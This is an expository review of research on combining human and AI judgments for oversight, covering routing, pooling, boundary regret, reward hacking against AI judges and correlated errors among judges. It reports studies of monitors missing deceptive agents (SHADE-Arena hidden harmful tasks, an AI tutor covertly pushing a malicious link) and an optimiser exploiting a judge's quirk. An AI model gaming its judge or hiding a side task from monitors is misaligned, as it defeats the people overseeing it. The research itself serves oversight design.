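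Raters overrelied on the AI despite an on-screen warning that its verdict could be wrong and its evidence misleading. In a further experiment, a bonus for accuracy equal to an hour's pay did not reduce overreliance either. Raters who saw an AI argument for each verdict did not overrely on the AI, but the arguments did not help them, perhaps because they ignored the very long text.

The researchers then collected enough evidence-assisted ratings to take a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised the accuracy of the combination from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of this improvement may have come from practice rather than the evidence, because this round was open to everyone who had taken part before, and its raters had more practice than those behind the earlier figure.

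A later round suggests that practice accounts for much of the difference. In that round, raters working alone were right on 74.1% of the 280 sentences, up from 67.3%. Combining the AI with their majority verdicts gave 90.3%, and showing them the evidence raised this only to 90.5%. Showing them everything, including the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, cut individual accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. Help that benefits new reviewers may therefore have no effect, or make them less accurate, after a few months of practice. The company's refund reviewers, who do the job every day, probably resemble the practised raters.

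### Why the gain shrank on other tasks

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) looked for the same benefit in nine datasets with 1,886 questions. These covered fact-finding, reading long stories, logic puzzles, expert-level science and spotting deceptive AI assistants. About 420 people from Prolific answered the questions, as did GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The researchers excluded one dataset from the routing test because the AI was right 98.3% of the time. They used 40% of the remaining questions to calibrate confidence and set thresholds, and the other 952 to test the result.

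On those 952 questions, the human majority was right 49.9% of the time and the AI 68.9%. The best routing method reached 69.3%, or about four more correct answers than the AI alone. The human majority was right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect router would have reached about 78%.

The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions those were. In the three deception datasets, people and the AI read transcripts and judged whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. The AI's confidence scored about 0.50 at separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones, with each of the 39 ways the researchers calculated it. On one of these datasets, the AI was confident even though it was wrong about 40% of the time. This is a serious problem for oversight because deception is one of the things reviewers most need to catch.

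This study can't rule out a moderate benefit. Xu and colleagues calculated in advance that they would need 1,500 questions to detect a gain like the one at Google DeepMind, but they had only 952 left for the test. They estimated that a study of this size would detect a true gain of 0.4 points only about one time in twenty. The participants were also lay people, some of whom were given graduate-level chemistry questions. Experts might have corrected more of the AI's mistakes, and a larger model would have made fewer.

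The two studies differ most in how people did on questions that were hard for the AI. In the Google DeepMind study, the human majority beat the AI by 11 points on these questions. In Xu and colleagues' study, the human majority scored 35.2% and the AI 37.7% on the 122 test questions where GPT-5-mini had the least confidence. GPT-5-mini's low confidence mostly meant that a question was hard for people too, so handing it to a person could not help much.

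The one dataset in the newer study that closely resembled the original task supports this explanation. It consisted of factual questions that people could answer by searching the web. On the 20 questions where the AI was least confident, people scored 45% and the AI scored 30%. Routing raised accuracy on the whole dataset from 86.7% to 88.3%, the same 1.6-point gain as at Google DeepMind. The gain amounts to only three questions out of 180, but it fits the idea that routing works when people can find something the AI missed.

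Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of assistance on the low-confidence questions. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the AI's own level. Most of the gain came on questions the AI had already answered correctly, where the gain added nothing to the combination. On the questions the AI got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be due to chance. The researchers describe this as overreliance, but it doesn't meet the Google DeepMind team's definition because people did no worse than they would have alone.

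The other kind of help split each question into smaller ones and gave people the ones the AI was unsure about. It worked fairly well for chains of facts but failed on every deception transcript in the low-confidence test. In one transcript, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click on a malicious link. GPT-5-mini turned the conversation into ten questions about gardening and did not include one about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

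### More opportunity, but no better routing

The small opportunity was only part of the problem. Shi and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the previous study, looked for tasks where people and AI were more evenly matched. They collected 3,957 items from eight datasets, on subjects such as dangerous plans by AI agents, deception and bias. Human panels of three were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. The opportunity was 12.7%, so a perfect router would have reached 78.0%.

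The routers they tested captured almost none of this. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and type of human help. Even with whichever routing rule did best on the test questions, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better party working alone. Confidence was informative, scoring 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Google's Gemini, but not informative enough to route cases well. Better calibration made the stated percentages more accurate but made it little easier to tell right answers from wrong ones.

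A router could also use the content of a case. In the deception transcripts from the earlier study, people tended to catch social manipulation while GPT-5-mini caught technical threats, which suggests sending each kind of case to whichever is better at catching it. Shi and colleagues had a language model route items using patterns like these. Compared with one of the confidence measures, this router found more of the cases where people could correct the AI, but it also replaced more of the AI's correct answers.

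Their results on assistance are more worrying than those of Xu and colleagues. People working alone were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong. When people saw three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, this fell to 20.6%, although overall accuracy hardly changed. Their judgments had become more like the AI's and so less useful as a check on it. On unsafe plans by AI agents, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with assistance. These comparisons are less reliable than those at Google DeepMind, because the researchers can't show that they assigned people to the groups at random. On some factual questions, the assistant also had no web search, while the version of the AI used for comparison did.

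The size of the opportunity also depends partly on the choice of tasks. Shi and colleagues kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, and their most common reason for rejecting a dataset was that AI already did too well on it. One rejected task was finding hidden backdoors in code. The model did this with 95.8% accuracy, so people may have little left to correct on tasks like it.

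### What earlier experiments say about human–AI teams

All three of these studies chose between verdicts that the AI and people had reached separately. In most earlier experiments, the person saw the AI's suggestion and then made the final decision, as the bail judges did. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, a fairly large difference, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

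The average combines opposite results, depending on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but where the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. One experiment used the same design for several tasks, and the AI was right 73% of the time at both spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. People alone scored 55% on the reviews, and with the AI's help they reached 69%, still below the AI. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

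In more than 95% of these systems, a person decided after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Their average gain was 0.22 standard deviations, but with so few results the true effect could be a substantial loss or a large gain. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence against giving a person the final say on every case when the AI is more accurate, but it provides very little evidence about routing.

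The meta-analysis helps explain why routing worked at Google DeepMind. Combining people with an AI usually fails when the AI is better overall, as it was there. But the threshold picked out 280 sentences on which people were better, so they could improve the results on those. The meta-analysis also found that showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average, which fits the results with the fact-checkers.

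Companies may not notice when combining people with AI makes their results worse. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro says that organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work, and recommends experiments that compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. A company that compares its AI-assisted reviewers only with unassisted ones will usually see an improvement, even when the AI alone would have done better than either.

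### Combining verdicts instead of choosing one

Routing uses one party's verdict on each case and ignores whatever the other knows. Pugnana and colleagues give an example of how this can lower accuracy, adapted here to the company. Suppose the right response to a return depends on whether the item is still within the return period, which the AI judge can read in the order record, and on whether the manufacturer has recalled it, which only the shop manager knows. The four combinations are equally common, and each calls for a different response. The AI and the manager can each narrow the choice to two responses and then have to guess, so each is right half the time. Any method of routing these cases using the order record will also be right half the time. If the manager tells the AI whether the item has been recalled, the AI can be right every time.

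Pooling combines complete verdicts, as the formula in the radiology experiment did, instead of separate facts. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* tested pooling on written descriptions of over 2,000 medical cases. The researchers used diagnoses from doctors and five language models to simulate groups of different sizes and kinds. Groups that mixed doctors and models were more accurate than individual doctors, single models, groups of doctors or groups of models. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, groups of models beat 85% of the doctors, but adding a doctor to such a group still improved its accuracy, because doctors often knew the right diagnosis when the models failed.

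Medical diagnosis suits pooling because there are many possible answers. Suppose a doctor and an AI are each right 60% of the time and their errors are unrelated. On a yes-or-no question, both are right 36% of the time and both are wrong 16% of the time, so when they agree they are right 69% of the time. If there are 20 equally likely wrong diagnoses, they choose the same wrong one only 0.8% of the time, so when they agree they are right 98% of the time. The company could apply this by asking both the reviewer and the AI judge to name the clause that an answer breaks, instead of just passing or failing it. The medical study used written cases rather than real patients, and its models are now old, so the size of the benefit today is uncertain.

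In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose a simple way to pool human and AI judgments on yes-or-no questions. A person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their verdict stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. The AI's verdict is therefore overturned only if two people independently reject it. They tested this method on ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks including diagnosing skin cancer, detecting fake videos and predicting rearrest. In all ten, it was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by an average of 4.45 points.

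The advantage arose because people were reluctant to change their first judgments. When the AI's answer differed from someone's first judgment and was right, that person switched to it only 34% of the time, while a second person who hadn't seen the AI's answer agreed with it 71% of the time. This reluctance helped when the AI was wrong, since people then rejected its answer 80% of the time and the second person did so only 47% of the time. But the AI was right in 77% of all cases, so the second person was the better choice overall.

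This seems to contradict the fact-checkers' overreliance. The explanation may be that people who have already made up their minds resist advice, while those who see the AI's reasoning first build their own judgment on it. Either way, the result is another reason to record reviewers' verdicts before showing them the AI's.

The reviewer who made the refund judge less accurate by overriding it could make it more accurate if a second reviewer had to agree. The first reviewer noticed 80% of the AI judge's mistakes but also objected to 5% of its correct verdicts. Suppose two such reviewers make unrelated errors, and the company overturns a verdict only when both object. They would both object to 64% of the 145 mistakes, which corrects about 93, and to only 0.25% of the 4,855 correct verdicts, which creates about 12 new mistakes. Accuracy would rise from 97.1% to 98.7%. The gain would be smaller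 with real reviewers, because they would make some of the same errors.

Pooling can still be worse than using the AI alone. If all errors are unrelated, two people and an AI do better than the AI alone on yes-or-no questions only when

(*h*/(1 − *h*))² > *a*/(1 − *a*).

With an AI that is right 90% of the time, each person has to be right more than 75% of the time. People who do little better than chance can meet this condition only if the AI is nearly as bad. In one of the ten datasets, where people identified fake hotel reviews only 51.1% of the time, some forms of AI advice with an explanation did better than pooling.

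Pooling also takes more human time, because one person has to judge every case and, in Berger and colleagues' datasets, a second person had to judge between 22% and 49% of them. For the company's 5,000 refund answers, the two reviewers would make about 5,360 judgments to remove a net 81 mistakes. The company could cut this work by setting a threshold and sending the reviewers only the answers on which the AI judge is unsure, but they would then miss its confident mistakes. The company gets too few questions about oxygen machines to learn a good threshold, but a therapist and the AI judge can each answer all of them separately.

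## When human knowledge changes a decision

Suppose the therapist reads an answer about a home oxygen machine and notices a danger that the AI judge missed. If the company was going to hold the answer back anyway, it has paid for the therapist's time and does exactly what it would have done without it. Counting correct verdicts, as most studies of routing and pooling do, can hide this problem. Whether a person is worth consulting depends on three separate questions:

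- Does the person know something the model doesn't?
- Does that knowledge improve the prediction?
- Does the better prediction change the action?

### Testing for extra knowledge

People can have useful information and combine it badly, as Einhorn's pathologists did, so comparing their accuracy with a model's doesn't settle whether they have information the model lacks. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) instead compare cases that are identical in the model's data. They studied 3,617 patients who came to emergency rooms with bleeding in the digestive tract. A standard formula, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, rates the risk from nine facts, such as pulse and blood pressure. It leaves out whether the patient takes blood thinners, which a doctor can ask.

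The researchers paired patients who matched on nine facts, then swapped the doctors' decisions within each pair. A swap changes the number of mistakes only if doctors admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two turned out to need hospital care. If the doctors had known nothing beyond the nine facts, swaps would remove mistakes as often as they add them. In 1,000 pairs, 42 swaps added mistakes and 2 removed them. That split would almost never happen by chance, so no formula limited to those nine facts could capture everything the doctors knew.

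Yet only 55% of the doctors' decisions were right in hindsight, while admitting everyone with a score above 7 would have been right 79% of the time. The doctors were trying not to send anyone home in danger, and they admitted 99% of the patients who needed care, whereas the rule would have admitted only 73%.

Exact matches become rare when a model uses many facts. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore look for groups of cases that no available model can tell apart. A group *S* qualifies if, for every model *f* under consideration,

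|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y* | *X* ∈ *S*)| ≤ *α*,

where *X* is the recorded data, *Y* is the outcome and *α* is a small number. Within the group, in other words, no model's predictions have more than a slight relation to the outcome. If a person's verdicts still track the outcome there, the person is adding something.

Eight leading models checked 500 chest X-rays for a collapsed lung, and for 148 of them all eight predicted that the condition was present. Radiologists who saw only the same images could still pick out some of the patients who didn't have it. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 had the condition and 42 did not. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but missed 17 of the 106, which makes 107 correct verdicts against the models' 106. This radiologist could tell patients apart where the models could not, but using the radiologist's verdicts instead would have led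 to only one fewer mistake, and would have done harm if missing a case is worse than a false alarm.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, returned to the bleeding patients to test whether the doctors' knowledge improved predictions. They sorted patients into seven groups that a small decision tree could not usefully divide further. On 724 new patients, adding the doctor's decision lowered the average squared error from 0.144 to 0.136, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

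They then looked at policies that, for each group of patients, admit everyone, discharge everyone, or leave the decision to the doctor. Doctors had admitted every patient in the highest-risk group, so automating that decision changed nothing. Another policy left the decision to the doctor in only one group and automated 86% of decisions. Under that policy, the share of patients admitted fell from 77.0% to 53.6% among those who didn't need care, but also from 99.7% to 97.4% among those who did. Clinical guidelines call for admitting at least 99% of patients who need care, so a hospital that follows them would keep asking its doctors.

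### From the cost of errors to a threshold

The costs of the two kinds of error determine how far an estimate has to move before the best action changes. Comparing expected losses, as for blocking a harmful command, also gives a threshold for treating a patient. If *p* is the probability that the patient is ill, *M* the cost of missing an illness and *F* the cost of a false alarm, the hospital should treat when

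*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If missing an illness is five times as bad as a false alarm, the hospital should treat a patient when the probability of illness is above 1/6, or about 0.17. Suppose a model puts one patient's probability at 0.40 and a radiologist's opinion raises it to 0.70. The hospital treats the patient either way. For another patient, the radiologist's opinion lowers the probability from 0.25 to 0.10, so the hospital no longer treats. The opinion changes the decision only for the second patient, even though it is slightly weaker evidence in that case.

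In the refund queue, a wrong answer is twenty times as bad as a delay, so the threshold for delaying an answer is about a 5% chance that it is wrong. Suppose a reviewer objects to 80% of wrong answers and 5% of correct ones, regardless of the AI judge's assessment.

| AI judge's verdict | Chance of error before review | If the reviewer approves | If the reviewer objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 68% | 31% | 97% |
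| Passed | 1.1% | 0.2% | 15% |

If the company can only send or hold an answer, reviewing flagged answers is a waste of time, because it should hold them whatever the reviewer says. A reviewer's objection to a passed answer does change the decision. Most managers would probably have people check the flagged answers instead, because those are the most likely to be wrong. That makes sense if the reviewer can also correct answers, or is accurate enough to justify releasing a flagged one, which requires approval to be more than 42 times as likely for a correct answer as for a wrong one.

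### Boundary regret

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, turn this reasoning into a measure. Let *b* be the model's belief about a case and *a*₀ the best action given that belief. After a person gives the answer *h*, the belief becomes *b*ₕ. Write *U*(*a*, *b*) for the expected payoff of action *a* under belief *b*, and *V*(*b*) for the expected payoff of the best action. Boundary regret is

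BR(*h*) = *V*(*b*ₕ) − *U*(*a*₀, *b*ₕ).

Boundary regret is the extra expected loss from sticking with the model's action after hearing the person's answer. When the radiologist lowers the estimate from 0.25 to 0.10, the expected loss, measured in false alarms, is 0.90 for treating the patient and 0.50 for not treating, so the boundary regret is 0.40. When the estimate rises from 0.40 to 0.70, the boundary regret is zero because treating is still the better action.

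Nobody knows the answer before asking, so the hospital has to average over the answers it might get. Shah and colleagues show that this average is exactly the value of consulting the person:

E[*V*(*b*ₕ)] − *V*(*b*) = E[BR(*h*)].

The proof starts from the fact that, if the hospital interprets the answers correctly, its possible new beliefs must average out to its present one. Otherwise it could predict which way it was going to change its mind, and should have changed it already. The expected payoff of a fixed action is an average weighted by the beliefs, so it doesn't change on average either, and E[*U*(*a*₀, *b*ₕ)] = *U*(*a*₀, *b*) = *V*(*b*). Substituting the first of these terms for *V*(*b*) on the left gives the result. Shah and colleagues verified the proof in the proof checker Lean. They note that the identity is a form of a classical result about the value of information, and they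 add its use for deciding which cases people should review.

Suppose the estimate is 0.25 and the radiologist is equally likely to move it to 0.10 or 0.40. Boundary regret is 0.40 if the estimate falls to 0.10 and zero if it rises to 0.40, so the consultation is worth 0.20 false alarms on average. If the consultation costs more than that, the hospital should treat the patient without it.

A consultation that didn't change the decision may still have been worthwhile. The radiologist who raised the estimate from 0.40 to 0.70 might instead have lowered it to 0.10 and changed the decision. Asking is worthless only if every possible answer would leave the estimate on the same side of the threshold.

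### The chest X-ray test

Shah and colleagues tested the measure on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had checked for five conditions, which gave 25 radiologist-condition pairs. The majority view of the other four radiologists served as the right answer. For each pair, under three assumptions about costs, the researchers estimated how much the radiologist's answer improved the model's prediction on each X-ray and how much boundary regret it produced. The last column of the table covers the tenth of X-rays on which the model and the radiologist disagreed most.

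| Costs | Threshold | Correlation of predictive gain with boundary regret | Strong disagreements with no boundary regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors equally bad | 1/2 | 0.48 | 11% |
| Missed case five times as bad | 1/6 | −0.05 | 28% |
| False alarm five times as bad | 5/6 | −0.11 | 97% |

The radiologists' answers were the same in every row. When false alarms were the worse error, the model's estimates rarely came near the threshold of 5/6, so even a strong disagreement almost never changed the action. In 18 of the 25 pairs, boundary regret was zero on every X-ray, so the correlation of −0.11 comes from the other seven. The negative signs probably mean little. With more models and radiologists, the three correlations were 0.47, 0.20 and −0.06.

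The researchers then compared ways of choosing which X-rays to review when there is time for only some of them. The next table shows the average gain per X-ray from reviewing 10%, where an ordinary correct decision scores 1 and one that avoids the worse error scores 5.

| How cases were chosen | Threshold 1/2 | Threshold 1/6 | Threshold 5/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected boundary regret | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.003 |
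| Closest to the action threshold | 0.074 | 0.097 | 0.003 |
| Model most uncertain | 0.074 | 0.077 | 0.000 |
| Most new information expected from the radiologist | 0.046 | 0.061 | 0.000 |
| At random | 0.039 | 0.053 | 0.001 |

Choosing by expected information did little better than choosing at random. Boundary regret did best when both errors were equally bad, beating closeness to the threshold in 24 of the 25 pairs and tying in the other. With a threshold of 1/6, it won three pairs and tied 22. Closeness to the threshold captured most of the benefit and is much easier to calculate, because it doesn't require predicting what the radiologist will say.

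These gains are probably larger than a company with a good model could expect. When both errors are equally bad, the gain is the increase in the share of correct decisions. Reviewing a random 10% of X-rays raised that share by 3.9 percentage points, so review corrected a net 39% of the decisions it covered, and the model alone must have been wrong at least about that often. Part of the gain may also not come from the radiologists. The researchers' adjustment to the model's confidence couldn't move an estimate across 50%, but the formula that added the radiologist's answer could also correct a bias that put estimates on the wrong side of 50%. In a separate test with highly accurate models that label everyday images, about 95% of the strongest disagreements had no boundary regret under any of the cost schemes.

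### What has to be known in advance

Before people can use boundary regret, they have to agree on how bad each kind of error is. Shah and colleagues tried choosing X-rays as if both errors were equally bad when a missed case was really five times worse. With a 10% budget, they got an entirely different set of X-rays and about 30% less benefit than with the correct weights. If the company's managers can't agree whether a dangerous oxygen answer is 20 or 200 times as bad as a delay, they won't agree on which answers the therapist should read.

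The probabilities also have to be calibrated. In one simulation, multiplying or dividing the model's estimated odds by about 2.7 made the person's answer appear to change the best action in about half of the cases where it actually made no difference.

The company also has to predict what the person is likely to say before asking. This requires many past cases with known outcomes that both the person and the model have judged. The company could collect these for refunds, but it has only a dozen checked oxygen answers and no cases for the new payment service. The method therefore works best where data are plentiful, which is also where people usually have least to add. For the oxygen answers, the company can at least ask whether anything the therapist might plausibly say would change its decision. Sturt's method needs no probabilities. It defines the value of expertise as the most that believing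 past choices were good can raise the guaranteed result of a new choice.

Even a correct calculation gives only an upper limit on how much the information will help, because the people who receive it may misuse it, as the radiologists did when they counted the same shadow twice.

### Deciding where to send reviewers

Several other papers from 2026 work out when to call in a person. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, study a model that predicts when the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. They assume, for illustration, that a missed warm day is as bad as 100 reviews and a false alarm is as bad as three. If the reviewer is always right, a day the model calls safe needs review when the chance of error is above 1%, but a day it calls too warm needs review only when that chance is above 33%, so a single confidence threshold can't work for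 both.

Yu and colleagues also built a separate estimator of the model's errors. It was slightly better than the model's own confidence at ranking which predictions were wrong, but using it to choose which predictions to review increased the overall loss from the equivalent of 0.42 reviews a day to 0.57. A 1% threshold requires accurate estimates of very small risks, and the estimator was trained on only 1,195 days of data.

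*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) adds that reviewers should prioritize errors they can fix. It ranks cases by the chance of error, the scope for intervention, the impact and the cost of review. On its benchmark, this ranking nearly tied with one based on risk alone on one measure and did better on another. The second result depends on assumptions about which types of error people can fix.

Information is the right criterion when the purpose is to learn something general rather than to decide a case. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) proposes sending AI reports to people in order of how much a human answer would add to the evidence for or against a hypothesis. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) aims for accurate averages for many tasks at once, such as the questions in a survey. If all the tasks are equally important and human answers cost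 the same, the best number of human answers for each task is proportional to the square root of the variance that the AI leaves unexplained. If the AI judge leaves four times as much variance unexplained for electronics refunds as for clothes refunds, the company should check twice as many electronics refunds. In a real survey of 68 questions, this method saved at most 4.5% of the human answers needed with an equal split. Boundary regret counts only the effect on the case under review, so the company should still audit some answers for which it is zero, or it won't find out when its probabilities have become inaccurate.

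A person may also need to judge only part of a case. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) divides the review of scientific papers into ten aspects. Under its rule, a person judges an aspect if the human judgment is hard to predict from the AI's and also matters for the overall score. Across 3,408 conference submissions, AI ratings plus human judgments of three aspects predicted the average score about as well as human judgments of all ten. The three were always originality, significance and the evidence for the claims. Choosing the aspects with the most expected disagreement between the AI and people worked considerably worse.

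Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract the human judgments from existing reviews. Most of those reviews also supplied the scores, so the results are probably optimistic. Their rule also never selected ethics, which fewer than 4% of reviews mentioned, because a rule based on variation can't measure the value of an aspect that rarely varies. They recommend that people always judge such aspects, which made almost no difference to accuracy. They also recommend that a random sample of papers still get a full human review.

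An agent can also search for missing information itself before it asks anyone. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models this choice. Once the agent has finished all the work it can do without the answer, it uses two thresholds for the number of failed searches to decide whether to search again or ask a person. Giving the agent more work that doesn't depend on the answer can make it ask sooner, which puts more demand on the person. The agent that is about to delete a folder could search for the owner's name a few times, then ask an engineer and carry on with something else.

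*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends basing human checkpoints on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Reversibility matters in the threshold formula because a mistake that can be undone does less harm, which raises the threshold for blocking an action. If deleting a folder that somebody needs is 50 times as bad as a delay, the company should block the request when the chance that somebody needs the folder is above 2%. An engineer who lowers the estimate from 10% to 1% therefore changes the decision. If the company keeps a copy of the folder for 90 days, a wrong deletion might be only four times as bad as a delay, and the threshold rises to 20%. The company would then approve the request even at 10%, so the engineer's lower estimate would not affect the decision.

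## How oversight differs from ordinary prediction

Most of the evidence so far comes from parole hearings, hospitals and admissions offices, where somebody usually finds out later whether the parolee reoffended or the patient died. The parolee does not get thousands of practice attempts against the prediction formula, and the parolee's misconceptions are not built into the formula. Nearly everyone also agrees on what counts as failure. These conditions may not hold when people or AI judges oversee an AI system, so some of the findings apply less well there than others.

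### Verdicts that nobody can check

Meehl's comparison between experts and formulas needs an outcome to score both sides against. The company has one for refund answers, because auditors can compare each answer with the written policy. The company will find it harder to establish whether the agent reported its own work honestly, or whether a customer who talks to the chatbot every night is worse off for it. Without an outcome, the company can't measure the accuracy of its reviewers or its AI judge.

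The usual substitute for reliable answers is expert opinion, but it can mislead once a judge is better than the experts. Suppose experts correctly classify 90% of the agent's reports as honest or dishonest, and an AI judge correctly classifies 95%, with unrelated errors. The AI judge will agree with the experts on 86% of the reports. A second judge that copies the experts will agree with them on all of the reports but be right about only 90%. A company that chose the judge that agreed more with the experts would get the less accurate one. Jain and colleagues expect reliable answers to become harder to collect as AI improves, and they suspect that such answers may already be unavailable for moral questions.

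Even a carefully built test can have debatable answers. Xu and colleagues took some of their transcripts from SHADE-Arena, where an AI agent has an ordinary task and a hidden harmful one. A transcript counted as deceptive if the agent completed both tasks and as innocent if it completed only the ordinary one. An agent that attempted the hidden task and failed could count as innocent, and a rater who flagged the attempt would be marked wrong. The researchers measured whether the deception succeeded, which is easier to establish than whether the agent attempted it.

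One way around the problem is to plant cases with known answers, as Anthropic did when it swapped dangerous commands into its testers' coding sessions. This provides outcome data quickly, so the methods for comparing experts with formulas can be used. But people can plant only the kinds of misconduct they have thought of, so a high score on planted cases is weaker evidence of performance on other kinds.

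### Training against the judge's verdicts

Developers often use an AI judge's scores to train another model. The model writes many answers, the judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. If the judge wrongly gives high scores to a rare kind of answer, training can make that mistake common.

Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers have a flaw that the judge never notices, and the judge passes all of these answers but only half of the others. If each round of training makes each kind of answer more common in proportion to its pass rate, the odds of a flawed answer double every round, and after ten rounds 91% of the answers have the flaw. A test before training would have found the judge making this mistake on only one answer out of 100.

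*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score as a sum of three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise.

Bias includes favoring long answers or flattery. Reward hacking happens when training raises the score by increasing the bias term while true quality stays the same or falls. Developers see only the total score, so reward hacking is hard to detect.

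*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a case in which an automatic optimiser learned to exploit a quirk of the judge that nobody had pointed out to it, because this raised the score more easily than doing the task better. Repairing a judge can also be slow. In the same article, six rounds of adjustments to a judge of code quality raised its exact agreement with experts from 25 to 28 of 54 software projects. The one change that helped was making the judge write out its reasons before giving a score.

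Training on an imperfect judge's scores can still be worthwhile. *RubricArmor* (2026) used AI-written scoring guides, called rubrics, to train three models, and all three improved on two general tests. The gains from its own rubrics held up better than a rival method's when the scoring was adjusted for length and style, which suggests less reward hacking. However, another AI model, GPT-4.1, scored the tests, so the results show that training for higher scores from one AI judge also raised scores from another, which is less reassuring if the two have the same biases.

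Using human raters doesn't remove the problem, because models trained on their ratings can learn to flatter them. Jain and colleagues suggest that a team of people and AI may be harder to exploit, since an answer would have to get past both. This is plausible, but their experiments did not test it.

A company that doesn't train models can create the same pressure by rewriting its chatbot's instructions until the AI judge passes more answers. About 1% of the refund answers the judge passed were wrong, but that figure came from answers written before the instructions were changed to get more passes. The company would have to measure the error rate again, even though the judge had not changed.

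### Mistakes that AI judges share

A company that doesn't fully trust its AI judge might add a second one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges both accept a false claim:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) · √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the judges' error rates on false claims, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If each judge accepts 8% of false claims and their errors are uncorrelated, only 0.6% of false claims get past both, so the second judge catches 92% of the first one's mistakes. If the correlation is 0.56, 4.8% get past both, and the second judge catches only 40% of the first one's mistakes.

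The figure of 0.56 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in each of 400 pairs. The models were 91–93% accurate, but they made mistakes together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated. By a standard statistical measure, the three models provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

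Other researchers have found the same problem with different models and tasks. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined how two large collections of models answered multiple-choice questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three language models with Jev, a cheaper judge that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text.

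| What the researchers measured | Observed | If errors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong (Kim and colleagues, 71 models) | 60% | 33% |
| The same measure in a second collection (Kim and colleagues, 349 models) | 42% | 13% |
| A unanimous verdict from nine judges is wrong (Kohli) | 9.1% | about 0.02% |
| A language model repeats one of Jev's most confident errors (Rao and Callison-Burch) | 96% | 50% |

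Some of this overlap occurs because hard questions are hard for every model, but Kohli estimates that difficulty explains at most about a third of the panel's shortfall. Some of the "errors" may also be mistakes in the human labels. People often disagreed about Kohli's sentences, and Rao and Callison-Burch note that noisy labels could help explain why their AI judges agreed with one another more than with the human raters. When several AI judges unanimously contradict a human label, the measurements alone can't show whether the label is wrong.

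Choosing judges from different companies reduces shared mistakes less than one might expect. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, leading models from different providers shared about as many errors as models from the same provider. Gorbett and colleagues tested simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. With one type of classifier, pairing different model families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared mistakes fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the rate of shared mistakes rose slightly.

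Mixing strong and weak models adds more independent information because their errors are almost unrelated, but the weak models also make more mistakes. On the 400 pairs, a majority vote of six leading models and five small ones was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a vote of just GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok. On a second set, about safety, the larger group did better, scoring 71.3% against 68.0%.

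In these experiments, models mostly judged the same material. Kim and colleagues also had one model grade another's answers, which is closer to oversight. The graders overrated weaker models, especially those from their own provider, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it themselves. They underrated stronger models because a grader can't give credit for a right answer to a question it gets wrong. An AI judge less capable than the model it oversees will therefore reject some of that model's best work.

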